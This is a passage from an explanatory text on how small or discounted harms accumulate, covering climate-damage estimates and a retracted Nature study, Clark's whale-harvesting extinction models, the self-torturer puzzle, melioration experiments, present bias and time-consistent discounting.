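Suppose an unusually hot year cuts output by 1% and normal weather follows. If heat affects only the level of output, the economy grows faster than usual the next year and returns to its old path. If heat affects growth, the economy resumes its usual pace from the lower base and never makes up the lost 1%. Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States*, call the first a temporary effect on growth and the second a permanent one. They place persistent effects, from which an economy recovers over some years, between the two. Output falls by the same 1% in the hot year in every case,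 so researchers have to look at later years to tell the cases apart.

If a permanent rise in temperature has a level effect, output stays 1% below its old path, whereas a growth effect lowers output by another 1% each year, leaving it 63% lower after a century than it would have been.

Suppose the economy produces 100 a year and would otherwise grow by 2%. At a discount rate of 4%, the level effect costs 51 in present value and the growth effect costs about 1,756, or 34 times as much. At a discount rate of 7%, the growth effect still costs 18 times as much.

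The best-known estimates differ almost as much. Models in the tradition of William Nordhaus's DICE put the cost of unabated warming at 2% to 3% of world output in 2099, according to Nath, Ramey and Klenow (2025) in *How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?* In these models, each period's warming lowers output only in that period. Estimates that follow a 2015 paper by Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel, which projected permanent effects on growth, are 20% to 30%.

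Nath and colleagues doubt that one country's growth can stay lower forever, because countries borrow each other's technology. They point out that income gaps between countries tend to last for decades, while gaps in growth rates tend to close. A hot country that innovates less can still adopt what others invent, so its growth slows for a time and then returns to the common rate, with income at a lower level.

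They then examined how output responded to unexpected temperature changes between 1960 and 2019. In a country with an average temperature of 25°C, an extra degree lowered output by about 1% that year and by slightly more five years later. About 40% of the extra warmth remained after one year and 20% after five, so some of the lasting damage came from continued heat. A researcher who overlooks this can mistake a repeated level effect for a growth effect.

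Nath and colleagues project that 3.7°C of warming would lower world output in 2099 by 8% to 13%, assuming that the effect of heat lasts beyond the current year but does not change growth permanently. The choice of assumption matters most in hot regions. For sub-Saharan Africa, they project a loss of 21%, compared with 5% if heat affects only the current year's output and 88% if it affects growth permanently. They call projections for already hot countries "tenuous" because these countries will reach temperatures that no country in the data has experienced.

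Kopits and colleagues, most of them EPA economists writing in their own names, compared the main studies using the same projections of climate and income. In a version dated October 2026, they report that studies with persistent effects imply U.S. losses of 0.4% to 3.4% of output by 2100. They also found that the projected loss falls dramatically if growth effects are even slightly less than permanent. This makes sense because any catching up stops the gap from widening without limit.

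Output is an incomplete measure of harm, however. These studies imply that a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2030 would cost Americans $10 to $65. Adding deaths from changing temperatures and wildfire smoke raises the range to $46 to $99.

Most recent studies in the comparison reject permanent effects, but the question is still open. Matthias Kalkuhl and Leonie Wenz concluded in 2020, using data from regions within countries, that warming changes the level of output but not its long-run growth. *The Effects of Climate and Weather on Economic Output* (2025) used the same kind of data and found a consistently significant effect on growth. In one specification, it also found a positive effect on the level of output.

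### Large losses without a growth effect

The largest recent estimate assumes that warming affects only the level of output, not its growth rate. Bilal and Känzig (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, estimate that a permanent rise of 1°C lowers world output by more than 20%. They project that if warming reaches 3°C above preindustrial temperatures by 2100, output per person will be 53% lower than without further warming, with a 95% confidence interval from 29% to 77%.

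Earlier researchers had compared countries in hotter and cooler years, removing anything that affected the whole world at once. Bilal and Känzig studied those shared effects by tracking world output after the planet as a whole was unexpectedly warm. When they applied their method to national temperatures, they found a loss of about 3% per degree, in line with earlier work. They argue that global temperature has a larger effect because droughts, storms and extreme rain depend more on the oceans and the global atmosphere than on a country's own temperature. Four kinds of extreme weather account for about half of the global effect they estimate.

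The world has already warmed by nearly a degree since 1960. Bilal and Känzig argue that such losses have been hard to see because the warming came in small steps and ordinary economic ups and downs concealed its effects. They estimate that by 2019 the warming had cut yearly world growth by a third, and that output per person would be more than 20% higher today without it.

A loss too gradual to notice is plausible but hard to confirm. Each year has only one global temperature, so six decades provide sixty observations, and a war or financial crisis in a warm year can look like an effect of the heat. Bilal and Känzig controlled for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates, and found similar effects in data going back to 1860. Kopits and colleagues still left the study out of their comparison, partly because its method makes it harder to control for other things that change over time.

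Estimates of the loss from 3°C of warming range from about 3% of world output to about half, according to *Die Kosten des Klimawandels*, an August 2026 German press briefing by Auffhammer, Schwarze and Seneviratne. The briefing lists among the open questions whether warming reduces the level of output or its growth rate. Settling that question would not close this gap, because the low estimate, from DICE, and the high one, from Bilal and Känzig, both assume level effects. The gap comes mainly from different estimates of how much damage each degree of global warming does.

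### The retraction of a widely used estimate

A study published in *Nature* in April 2024 projected a much earlier loss. In *The economic commitment of climate change*, Kotz, Levermann and Wenz used data from more than 1,600 regions to estimate how long the effects of temperature and rainfall on growth persist. They concluded that the world was already committed to an income loss of 19% within 26 years, regardless of future emissions. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a forum of central banks and financial supervisors, used the results to update its climate scenarios, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*.

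*Nature* published two critiques of the study in August 2025. Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that follows scientific corrections, reported that the first concerned anomalies in the data for a single country, Uzbekistan. The study had projected a loss of 62% by 2100, about three times earlier estimates of the same kind, and removing Uzbekistan brought the figure into line with them. One of the critics was Hsiang, who co-wrote the 2015 paper behind the large growth-effect estimates, so the objection came partly from a researcher whose own work had found large damage. In the second critique, Christof Schötz argued that the study had treated regions as more independent than they are, and that its results were not statistically significant once this was properly corrected.

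The researchers accepted most of the criticism and revised their data and methods. Their estimate of the loss after 26 years fell only from 19% to 17%, but its uncertainty range widened. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the researchers retracted the paper on December 3, 2025. They planned to resubmit a new version, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still did not account for strong correlations between distant but economically similar regions.

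The retraction removes one estimate but does not settle the question of growth effects. It also shows that when projections let yearly effects accumulate, errors in those effects accumulate too. Pielke (2025), a political scientist critical of much climate economics, says in his newsletter *Too Big to Fail* that correcting the Uzbek data cut the projected loss in 2100 by about two thirds and left it statistically indistinguishable from zero throughout the century. In *Cargo Cult Climate Economics*, Pielke (2026) endorses an argument by Curtin and Burgess that data of this kind cannot reveal the relationship between climate and the economy at all.

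If they are right, a planner can no longer rely on the estimates but still faces the risk. In the example with a 4% discount rate, a one-in-ten chance of a permanent growth effect raises the expected loss from 51 to about 222. The evidence is now better for persistent effects than for permanent ones, but a planner would have to be very confident that the effects aren't permanent to leave that case out.

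### Harvesting a stock that breeds

Harvesting fish or whales does damage by depleting a stock, rather than by adding to one as pollution does. Each animal killed also removes the descendants it would have had. The stock equation needs only small changes, so that next year's population equals this year's plus natural growth, minus the catch.

In 1973, the mathematician Colin Clark (no relation to the White House memorandum) asked how far a profit-seeking owner would let such a population fall. Suppose first that catching an animal costs nothing and that every animal sells for the same price. The owner can sell one more today and invest the money, which earns the discount rate, r. Or the owner can leave it in the sea, where it adds to the population's yearly growth, and harvest the extra growth every year. If F(x) is the yearly growth of a population of size x, then one more animal adds F′(x),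 the marginal growth. The owner keeps catching while r is higher than F′(x) and holds the population where the two are equal:

F′(x) = r

Clark worked with populations whose growth slows as they fill their habitat. The standard example is logistic growth,

F(x) = m × x × (1 − x/K)

where K is the largest population that the habitat supports and m is the growth rate when the population is very small. Marginal growth is then m × (1 − 2x/K), and the owner's best stock is x = (K/2) × (1 − r/m).

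At a discount rate of zero, the owner of a whale population with a carrying capacity of 100,000 and a maximum growth rate of 8% a year would hold 50,000 whales, the stock that gives the largest sustainable catch, 2,000 a year. At 4%, the owner would hold 25,000 and catch 1,500 a year. At 8%, the best stock is zero, because the marginal growth of any surviving population is below 8% and the owner would earn more by catching every whale and investing the proceeds.

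The owner in the last case has done the arithmetic correctly. Killing all 25,000 whales now means giving up a catch of 1,500 a year for ever. That catch has a present value of 18,750 whales at a discount rate of 8% and 37,500 at 4%, so killing them all is more profitable at 8% but not at 4%.

### The price of a blue whale

Clark's result became famous through the example of slow breeders such as blue whales. As Cherfas summarises it in *The price of whales*, money multiplies faster than whales, so a whaler has a reason to deplete the stock rather than harvest it sustainably. *Economics of Environment*, a University of Houston radio script, imagines a company that killed every blue whale in 1960 and would now earn more in interest on the proceeds than it could by whaling.

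That comparison leaves out plans that reduce the population without wiping it out, which can be more profitable than either option. Suppose the imaginary population stands at 50,000 and the interest rate is 5%. Killing every whale and investing the proceeds earns the value of 2,500 whales a year, compared with 2,000 from the largest sustainable catch. If the owner instead reduces the population to 18,750 and keeps it there, investing the proceeds from the other 31,250 earns the value of 1,562 whales a year, and the survivors provide an annual catch of 1,219, for a total of 2,781.

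Catching whales costs money, and whales become harder to find as their numbers fall. Suppose a voyage costs the price of ten whales and catches one whale for every 1,000 alive. It breaks even when there are 10,000 whales. Below that number, voyages lose money, so no whaler who cares about profit will hunt, whatever the discount rate.

Capture costs also affect the owner's plans well above the break-even point, because a larger population makes every catch cheaper. Clark, Clarke and Munro (1979), in *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks*, give the rule for this case. If p is the price of an animal and c(x) the cost of catching one from a population of size x, the owner holds the population where

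F′(x) − c′(x) × F(x)/(p − c(x)) = r

The cost falls as the population grows, so c′(x) is negative and the second term adds to the return on leaving animals alive. The best stocks for the voyages just described are as follows.

| Discount rate | Whales kept if capture is free | Whales kept with capture costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 55,000 |
| 4% | 25,000 | 36,800 |
| 8% | 0 | 25,000 |
| 20% | 0 | 14,700 |

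In Clark's analysis, extinction therefore maximises profit only if catching the last animals is still profitable and the discount rate r is high enough relative to the population's growth potential m. If capture is free, the first condition always holds and the second requires only that r be at least m. If capture is costly but catching the last animals is still profitable, a rate just above m may not be enough, because a larger stock makes animals cheaper to catch.

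Clark and colleagues found that an owner who has already bought a fleet and can't resell it ignores its price from then on, and so fishes the stock down further than someone who still has to pay for ships. If ships make up half the cost of each voyage, the best stock at a 4% discount rate drops from 36,800 to about 31,500 while the ships last. But in the same model, when other people have already depleted the population, the most profitable policy can be to stop catching altogether until it recovers.

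### How costly the last animals are to catch

Extinction came about more easily in some other economists' models than in Clark's. In Vernon Smith's model, for instance, harvesting led to extinction whenever a species grew slowly enough. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, traced this result to Smith's assumption that each extra fisherman catches less than the last, even when the number of fish stays the same. A small enough crew can then always make a profit, however few fish remain. Sinn thought it more realistic to assume that a fisherman's catch depends on the number of fish and not on the number of other fishermen. On that assumption, the cost of catching a fish rises without limit as the fish disappear, and extinction is never the best plan, even for a species that breeds very slowly.

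Sinn mentioned two exceptions. Some animals gather in herds or shoals, as Peruvian anchovies do, so catching them may stay easy until the last shoal has gone. And some species die out once their numbers fall below a minimum, perhaps because mates can't find each other. If the imaginary whales need a population of 12,000 to sustain themselves, and whalers can make a profit until only 10,000 are left, they can doom the species without hunting the last whale. Berck (1979), in *Open Access and Extinction*, concluded that when anyone may hunt, extinction depends entirely on which of these two numbers is larger. A pause in hunting can save the species only if enough animals are still alive when it begins.

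A planner who overlooks such a minimum makes a factual mistake, unlike an owner who discounts the future at 8% a year and knowingly sells the last whale.

### Stocks that are worth something alive

Suppose each living whale earns the owner v a year, for example from tourists. The rule without capture costs then becomes F′(x) + v/p = r, where p is the price of a dead whale. At a discount rate of 8%, the owner, who would otherwise kill every whale, keeps 12,500 of them if v is 2% of p and doesn't hunt at all if v is 16% of p.

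Olson and Roy (1996), in *On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Nonconcave Production*, proved more generally that conservation can be the best plan even when the discount rate is higher than the population's growth at every size. This holds if returns depend strongly enough on the size of the stock, because a larger stock lowers capture costs or because people value the species. In their numerical example, each additional animal adds at most 0.37 animals to yearly growth. At a discount rate of 45%, the best plan still preserves the population if it starts large enough, and exterminates it only if it starts small.

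At a 47% discount rate, however, the best plan is to exterminate small and large populations and preserve only those in between. In this example, a larger stock reduces the benefit of leaving more animals for next year. An owner who starts with many animals would therefore leave so few that killing the rest would become worthwhile, so it is better to kill them all at once. Their result implies that extinction is less likely than Clark's simplest case suggests, but no single number of animals is safe at every discount rate.

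### Whaling without an owner

In practice, most whalers did not own the whales. A captain who spared one left it for a competitor, so its future offspring were worth nothing to him. Clark showed that such open access leads to the same outcome as an infinite discount rate (his work is reviewed in *The Conservation and Exploitation of Vulnerable Resources*). In the example with capture costs, whalers would reduce the population to 10,000, the point at which voyages stop being profitable, however patient each of them was. The loss each whaler imposes on the others is an externality, which lowering the discount rate does not correct.

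In *Saving the Whales*, Allen and Keay investigated how much discounting mattered for the eastern Arctic bowhead, which Dutch whalers hunted in the industry's early days. They found that regulation aimed purely at the industry's profit could have saved the whales and raised the whalers' incomes. Discounting therefore did not make this species' extinction likely.

Economists often recommend giving such a resource to a single owner. Clark showed that an impatient owner may drive it to extinction, but the outcome also depends on the starting population. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, dropped the assumption that every animal sells for the same price and let each extra animal caught in a year bring in less than the last. An owner of a large population then has a reason to spread the catch over time. Even if the discount rate is above the species' growth potential,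 a large population can survive under the most profitable plan while a small one does not.

Cropper's other result concerns species with a minimum viable population. If hunting is still profitable below the minimum, extinction is the most profitable plan at any discount rate above zero, provided the population starts close enough to the minimum. Just above the minimum, births barely exceed deaths, so recovery is very slow. Suppose the minimum is 1,000 and the number above it grows by at most 8% a year. A population of 1,010 needs at least sixty years to reach 2,000, and a population of 1,001 needs at least ninety. Cropper noted that open access may have brought the population so low, in which case a profit-maximising owner who arrives afterwards will hunt it to extinction.

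## Accepting one small harm at a time

When damage is convex, a planner that correctly measures the extra harm of each act will stop in time, because the harm of a further act eventually exceeds its benefit. It is less clear what protects a planner when each further act seems worth taking, no matter how many came before, but the whole series is plainly a disaster. Philosophers have argued since 1990 about whether this can happen and what a rational agent should do if it does.

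### The self-torturer

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man who agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. The dial's settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000, in steps so small that he cannot feel the difference between adjacent settings. At the start of each week he may try any settings he likes, after which the dial returns to where it was. He then either leaves it there or moves it up by one for $10,000, and he can never turn it back down.

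Settings that are far enough apart do feel different. At 1,000 he is in so much pain that he would give back the $10 million to return to 0. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, points out that the pain doesn't have to be especially intense at any one moment to ruin his life, because it never stops.

The man prefers setting 1 to setting 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. Economists call such circular preferences intransitive. He can try every setting in advance, and Quinn assumed that he has the willpower to stop, but each step up still looks better to him than staying put.

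Less painful cases have the same structure. White passes a doughnut shop on his way to the train, and one doughnut makes no noticeable difference to his health, however many he has already eaten. In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore describes an official deciding how many citizens to order to cut their carbon emissions. Whatever the number, she would rather order one fewer, but she would rather order everyone than no one.

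### Can every step be harmless?

The puzzle cannot arise if the man can put a dollar value on the pain at each setting. Avoiding the pain at setting 1,000 is worth more than $10 million to him, and he gets there in 1,000 steps, so each step adds an average of more than $10,000 worth of pain. At least one step must therefore add pain that outweighs the $10,000 he receives for taking it.

Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, make a related argument about how the settings feel. Suppose the man records his discomfort each time he visits a setting. The same setting may feel different on different occasions, so over time he builds up a record of how often it causes no discomfort, slight discomfort, great pain and so on. If setting 0 never causes discomfort, and every setting has the same record as the one below it, then setting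 1,000 never causes discomfort either. Quinn's description therefore contradicts itself, and the record has to change somewhere along the dial.

This doesn't require unlimited powers of perception. A meter that displays only whole kilovolts doesn't register most small increases in voltage, but one of them will move it from 0 to 1. Voorhoeve and Binmore also suggest that neighbouring settings might seem identical because the memory of one blurs into the experience of the next, or because the feeling of a current depends on the current just before it.

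In their example, the man feels slight discomfort 18% of the time at setting 10 and 19% at setting 11. That increase adds three to four days of discomfort a year, or about 146 days over forty years. Many people would accept this for $10,000, but it is still a harm, and higher up the dial a similar step replaces days of great pain with days of very great pain.

The philosopher Erik Carlson revised the puzzle so that a step may cause slightly more pain, but never enough to outweigh $10,000. Voorhoeve and Binmore reply that anyone who judges every step this way is using a shortcut that the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein had studied. People who use it ignore the respect in which two options are similar and decide by the one in which they clearly differ. Neighbouring settings are similar in pain and $10,000 apart in money, so the man considers only the money.

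This shortcut can make preferences circular with only three options. Suppose an employer scores job applicants on intelligence and experience, ignores one-point gaps, and goes by intelligence when both gaps are larger.

| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

The employer prefers A to B and B to C, both times because of experience, but prefers C to A because of intelligence. Tversky got real people to form circular preferences like these. When he pointed this out, they typically thought they had made a mistake.

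To avoid the shortcut, Voorhoeve and Binmore propose comparing each setting with a distant one. The man could ask how much money at setting 0 would be as good as moving to setting 11, and the answer might be $60,000. He might find that he would pay $50,000 to avoid setting 749, although it comes with $7.49 million. This gives each setting he compares a dollar value, so his ranking of those settings can't be circular. He can then check the results by repeating the comparisons from setting 1,000.

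A planner can do the same by comparing a lake's current condition with its condition before the first discharge, rather than last year. This advice is hard to fault if the planner is willing to revise its step-by-step judgements. But Quinn wanted to know what someone who keeps these preferences should do. Portmore thinks that telling the man to get better preferences evades the question, because he may be unable to change them.

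The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh accepts that a man whose preferences really are intransitive should go all the way to 1,000, because stopping at any earlier point would leave him worse off than going one step further. Chrisoula Andreou, who reports this view, rejects it, as do most writers on the puzzle.

### Stopping at a setting chosen in advance

Quinn argued that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point before he starts and keep to it unless he learns something he had not foreseen. If he planned to stop at 300, he already knew he would want to go on to 301 when he got there, so that wish is not new information. The philosopher Michael Bratman adds that the man should expect to regret abandoning the plan, because the plan is his best protection against ending up in unacceptable pain.

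Andreou likewise holds that an agent should not always follow its preferences among the options in front of it. She distinguishes ranking options against each other from appraising each one separately. The man's preferences run in a circle, so they don't rank 1,000 last, but he can still appraise life at 1,000 as terrible and life at some lower setting as good. That gives him enough reason to stop somewhere in the good range, even though no setting in it is the best.

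White objects that plans don't always explain what goes wrong. If the man never makes a plan, assumes he will stop before the pain gets too bad, and ends up at 1,000, he has broken no plan but has clearly acted irrationally. If he had stopped in time, he would have avoided that irrationality without a plan. White concludes that we should judge the man by the plans he could reasonably have adopted at the outset, whether or not he adopted one. On this view, an agency that never set a limit on pollution can't defend its thousandth permit by saying that it broke no limit.

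White discusses a different explanation from Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, who compare the man to someone writing a book. No particular hour of typing is necessary to finish the book, but a writer who skips every hour will never finish it. Similarly, the man wants a life without much pain, and no single step ruins that aim. His mistake is in the whole pattern of choices, and no individual choice need be irrational. This explanation fits the case well but gives the man little guidance about when to stop.

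Portmore argues that the best next step may not be what the man ought to do. Suppose he resolved to stop at 50 and has now reached it. Portmore grants that being at 51 would satisfy the man's preferences better, but he can get there in only two ways. He might knock the dial by accident, but he doesn't control that, and nobody ought to do something they can't choose to do. Or he might reconsider his resolution because he wants another $10,000, which is the temptation he made the resolution to resist. Portmore considers this irrational unless something relevant has changed, and holds that nobody ought to do what they can do only by responding badly to their reasons.

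He accepts an odd consequence of his argument, which is that the man should take a pill that would make him advance to 51 and stop there. So he objects to how the man gets to 51, not to where he ends up. The argument rests mainly on the intuition that people shouldn't abandon a resolution because of the temptation it guards against, and someone who doesn't share that intuition has little reason to stop at 50.

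It also matters whether the man will stop. If he will go on to 1,000 once he starts, some philosophers would tell him to refuse even the first step. Portmore disagrees, because the man could resolve now to stop at 50 and would then do so. Portmore may be right about the man. But if an agency has exceeded all its previous limits, what it is likely to do seems a better guide to whether to give it a first permit than what it could do.

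### Harm spread across many agents

The self-torturer harms only himself. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and persons*, described a similar case in which the harm is divided among many people. A thousand torturers have a thousand victims. In the past, each torturer turned up the current on one victim in a thousand imperceptible steps. Now each torturer presses a button once, which turns up the current on all thousand victims by one such step. The victims end up in the same agony as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

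Parfit thought that these "harmless torturers" act wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together harm people. The total pain each torturer causes also supports this conclusion. If each press adds on average a thousandth of a victim's agony, a torturer who affects a thousand victims causes as much pain as one who inflicts all of a single person's agony. Voorhoeve and Binmore's argument gives a reason to think that the average is above zero, even if the victims notice no difference.

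The arithmetic helps less if the pain levels off. Suppose the victims are already in full agony after 900 presses. Each of the thousand torturers can then truthfully say that the others would have caused the same agony without him. Judging each torturer by the marginal damage he does would excuse them all, so accounting for the harm requires judging what they do together.

Planning ahead does not solve this problem, because each torturer controls only his own button. The same is true of many choices that nobody would call wrong. The end of passenger trains to Ithaca, New York, prompted Kahn (1966) to write *The tyranny of small decisions*. The trains ran in all weather, but travellers preferred to drive, fly or take the bus when conditions were good, and the railway could not cover its costs from the remaining passengers' fares.

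Suppose that 1,000 travellers would each pay $50 a year to know that a train will run when it snows, and that the line loses $30,000 a year. Keeping it open is worth $50,000 a year to them, so closing it makes them $20,000 a year worse off overall. But a traveller who drives on a sunny day saves time and hardly affects the line's losses. Nobody asks the travellers whether they want to lose the train, though they would all vote for a yearly charge of $30 each to keep it.

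In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), Kahn made the general point that a hundred consumers may each make a small choice, and the market may combine these into a large one that they would have voted against. The consumer can then be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts in which he exercises his sovereignty". Kahn thought that businesses are less exposed to this because each of their decisions already takes into account what many customers will do. This suggests that people making larger decisions take more of the cumulative harm into account, but only harm to people who matter to them.

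### Choosing by the current payoff

People also overlook harm to themselves, even when it costs them money within a minute. Herrnstein and Prelec (1991), in *Melioration*, argued that choices people make little by little, such as how often to exercise or how much to save, can be reliably worse by their own preferences than they need to be. Melioration is their word for choosing the option with the highest immediate payoff while ignoring how that choice changes later payoffs. The ignored effect resembles an externality, except that it falls on the person choosing.

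*Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) describes an early experiment in which 17 volunteers had ten minutes to earn as much as they could by pressing either of two keys. Each press earned two cents and was followed by a wait. The wait was always two seconds shorter after key 1 than after key 2, but both waits grew longer the more often the volunteer had chosen key 1 in the last ten presses. The researchers gave the volunteers 100 practice choices but did not tell them the rule.

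The best strategy was to press key 2 every time until the last few presses. Pressing key 1 every time earned only 67% as much. None of the 17 participants found the best strategy, and 16 of them pressed key 1 more often than key 2. More than 40% pressed key 1 at least nine times out of ten.

Herrnstein and colleagues then ran new experiments to test when people notice the later cost. Subjects did better when it arrived quickly. On a scale where 1 is the best strategy, they scored 0.81 when payoffs depended on their last six choices and 0.67 when payoffs depended on their last twenty. They also did better when they could read the payoff as a number. They chose the tempting option about 30% of the time when it always paid a slightly larger coin, but almost 80% of the time when it paid the same coin slightly sooner.

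Explaining the rule helped less than one might expect. The researchers gave different instructions to three groups of twelve and recorded how often participants chose the tempting option near the end of the session.

| Instructions | Share of tempting choices |
|---|---|
| No hint | 86% |
| Repeated choices may change the speed of payoffs | 73% |
| Which option speeds up payoffs and which slows them down | 40% |

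Even with the explicit hint, only three of the twelve participants came close to the best strategy. Some of the others said they had not fully believed the hint, or that the results of their own choices had made them doubt it. The tempting option did bring a reward sooner each time they tried it.

Impatience seems to have played only a small part. In another experiment, subjects lost a coin each time one dropped, so impatiently picking the faster coin would slow their losses in the long run. They did slightly better than when they were earning coins, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

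If the main problem is that people can't see the later harm, showing it to them should help. In *Individuals' insight into intrapersonal externalities*, Stillwell and Tunney (2012) gave 49 people a game with two buttons and 150 "game units" to use in each session. Pressing the short-term button earned 10 points, and pressing the long-term button earned 5. Each press used 1 unit, plus 0.2 units for every short-term press among the last ten. The screen showed the points and the units separately.

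One short-term press adds 0.2 units to the cost of each of the next ten presses. Those 2 units would have paid for two long-term presses, together worth 10 points, so the player gains 5 points now and gives up 10 later. Those 10 points are the shadow price of the press, just as H is the shadow price of the act in the running example. Choosing only the short-term button earned 530 points in a session, while choosing only the long-term button earned 750.

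Over eight sessions, the players increasingly chose the long-term button. Paying by results made no difference to scores, which averaged 5,021 points for players paid that way and 5,026 for those on a fixed fee. Players could succeed by knowing only that one button tended to raise the cost and the other to lower it, without understanding how the last ten presses determined it.

In *Melioration as Rational Choice*, Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013) question whether the volunteers in such experiments are irrational. They built a mathematical model of an ideal learner and found that, given the same observations as their participants, even this learner could conclude that the tempting option was better in the long run. Their analysis does not settle whether the participants should have explored more. But it suggests that many of them were mistaken about which option was better in the long run,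 rather than too impatient to choose it. A program that learns from quick feedback is prone to the same error.

### Planning to refuse next year

Other agents know all the facts and still act against their own plans. The usual explanation is present bias, which means giving extra weight to whatever happens today. Economists represent it by multiplying everything after today by a constant, β, between 0 and 1:

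PV = N₀ + β × [N₁/(1 + r) + N₂/(1 + r)² + N₃/(1 + r)³ + …]

When β is 1, this is the ordinary present value. In the running example, with a discount rate of 3%, the harm of 33.3 normally rules out the act. If β is 0.5, the harm counts for only 16.7 because all of it comes later, while today's benefit of 20 still counts in full. If the agent considers acting next year instead, β reduces both the benefit and the harm, since both lie in the future.

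| Choice, as the agent sees it today | Benefit | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act today | 20 | 16.7 | 3.3 |
| Act next year | 9.7 | 16.2 | −6.5 |

The agent therefore acts today and plans to refuse next year. When next year comes, the numbers in the first row apply again, so the agent acts again. It does this every year, always intending to stop, and after a century it faces a harm of 100 a year.

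An agent without present bias that discounts at 6% would also value the harm at 16.7 and act every year. The damage would be the same, but this agent would have planned it from the start, whereas the present-biased agent never wanted it. By the present-biased agent's weights today, acting once and then stopping is worth 3.3, never acting is worth 0, and acting every year is worth −219. It would give up as much as 222 today for a binding rule that made it stop from next year on, more than eleven times what it gains from a single act.

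Foreseeing the problem isn't enough to solve it. Suppose the agent knows it will act next year regardless of what it intends now. Acting today still adds 3.3, because today's choice doesn't change the later ones. The agent would refuse only if it could tie its later choices to this one, for instance by treating today's decision as a precedent it will always follow.

George Ainslie and Richard Herrnstein found reversals of this kind in pigeons, as they report in *Preference Reversal* (1981). They offered the birds a small reward almost immediately or a larger one after four seconds, and all the birds at first preferred the small one. When the experimenters delayed both rewards by the same amount, all the birds switched to the larger. When they removed the extra delay, four birds went back to the small reward and two kept choosing the large one. Ainslie describes the value of a delayed reward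 as a hyperbola, which falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Lattimore and Hutter note in *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) that many people would similarly rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

Lattimore and Hutter proved exactly which weights avoid such reversals. A planner is time-consistent in every situation only if the weights it uses later are proportional to those it gave the same dates at the start. If it first gives 2050 twice the weight of 2060, it must still do so in 2049. A planner whose weights depend only on how far away a date is can meet this condition only by discounting at a constant rate. The officials broke this rule when they restarted their declining schedule in year 50 and then cancelled spending that the original plan had approved.

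A planner can also solve this problem without a constant rate, by attaching any set of weights to calendar dates and never moving them. Lattimore and Hutter also showed that small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors, can cause only small losses, as measured by the planner's original weights.

### Always waiting one more step

Large departures can be much worse. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can collect a single reward at any step. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on, approaching 1. The agent gives full weight to the current step and the next, and none to later steps.

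At the first step, the agent compares a reward of 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and decides to wait. At the second step it compares 2/3 with 3/4, and waits again. The next reward is always larger, so the agent never collects anything and earns zero, although at every step it plans to collect at the next one.

An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.9 would value the rewards at 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583 at the first four steps, and less after that, so it would collect 3/4 at the third step. Even an agent that cared about nothing after the tenth step would wait until then and collect 10/11. The agent that earns nothing does so because its horizon moves forward with it, not just because the horizon is short.

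A planner that discounts at 7% postpones differently when it never pays the repair bill that grows by 3% a year. It intends from the start never to pay, and would make the same decision if it saw the whole future. The agent with the two-step look-ahead would not endorse its future if it saw it, because it wants the reward and expects to have it one step from now.

Many programs that play games like chess also look a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter think these programs rarely fail seriously in this way, presumably because few games keep offering a slightly better reward for waiting.

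### Choosing the whole plan at once

Suppose each agent had to choose its entire course of action at the start and could not change it later. The agent with the two-step look-ahead would choose to collect 2/3 at the second step. The present-biased agent would act only once, so the harm would stay at 1 a year. If it chose a year before its first opportunity, it would not act at all, because the benefit and the harm would then both carry the extra weight of 0.5.

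The self-torturer would choose one setting from the whole dial, so he could no longer reach 1,000 one step at a time. If his preferences were still circular, he would find no best setting and would have to settle for a good one. People who choose by the current payoff would do better only if they knew, and believed, how each choice affects later ones.

A binding plan makes no difference for other agents. The planner that discounts the running example at 7% still approves the whole series. A harmless torturer who plans his whole career still controls only one of the thousand buttons. Each rail traveller could draw up a perfect lifetime travel plan and still not save the train, because the travellers need a way to decide together.

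Errors in a plan's figures also become errors in the plan. Suppose an official rounds damage to a river to the nearest whole unit, and each of 500 permits causes 0.4 units of damage a year. The official records zero for each permit, so approving all 500 at once appears to do no damage, when it actually does 200 units a year. To find the total damage, the official has to compare the river before the first permit with its estimated state after all 500, instead of adding up the entries.

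## Expected value when the distant benefit is very large

A planner that compares whole plans can still go badly wrong if one figure in a plan is far larger than all the others. Suppose a project is certain to cause 100 units of harm today and has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a trillion units of benefit at some distant date. Without discounting, the expected benefit is a million units, so the project passes with a net expected value of 999,900. It would still break even if the harm were 10,000 times larger, or if the planner had overestimated the chance of success by a factor of 10,000.

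If the benefit is due in a thousand years, a discount rate of 1% cuts its expected value to 48, and the project fails the expected-value test. The problem therefore arises mainly for planners that reject pure time preference, as most moral philosophers do.

### How many people are still to come

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give the best-known argument that planners do face distant benefits of this size. Longtermism is roughly the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. Their strong version is a claim about value. It holds that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

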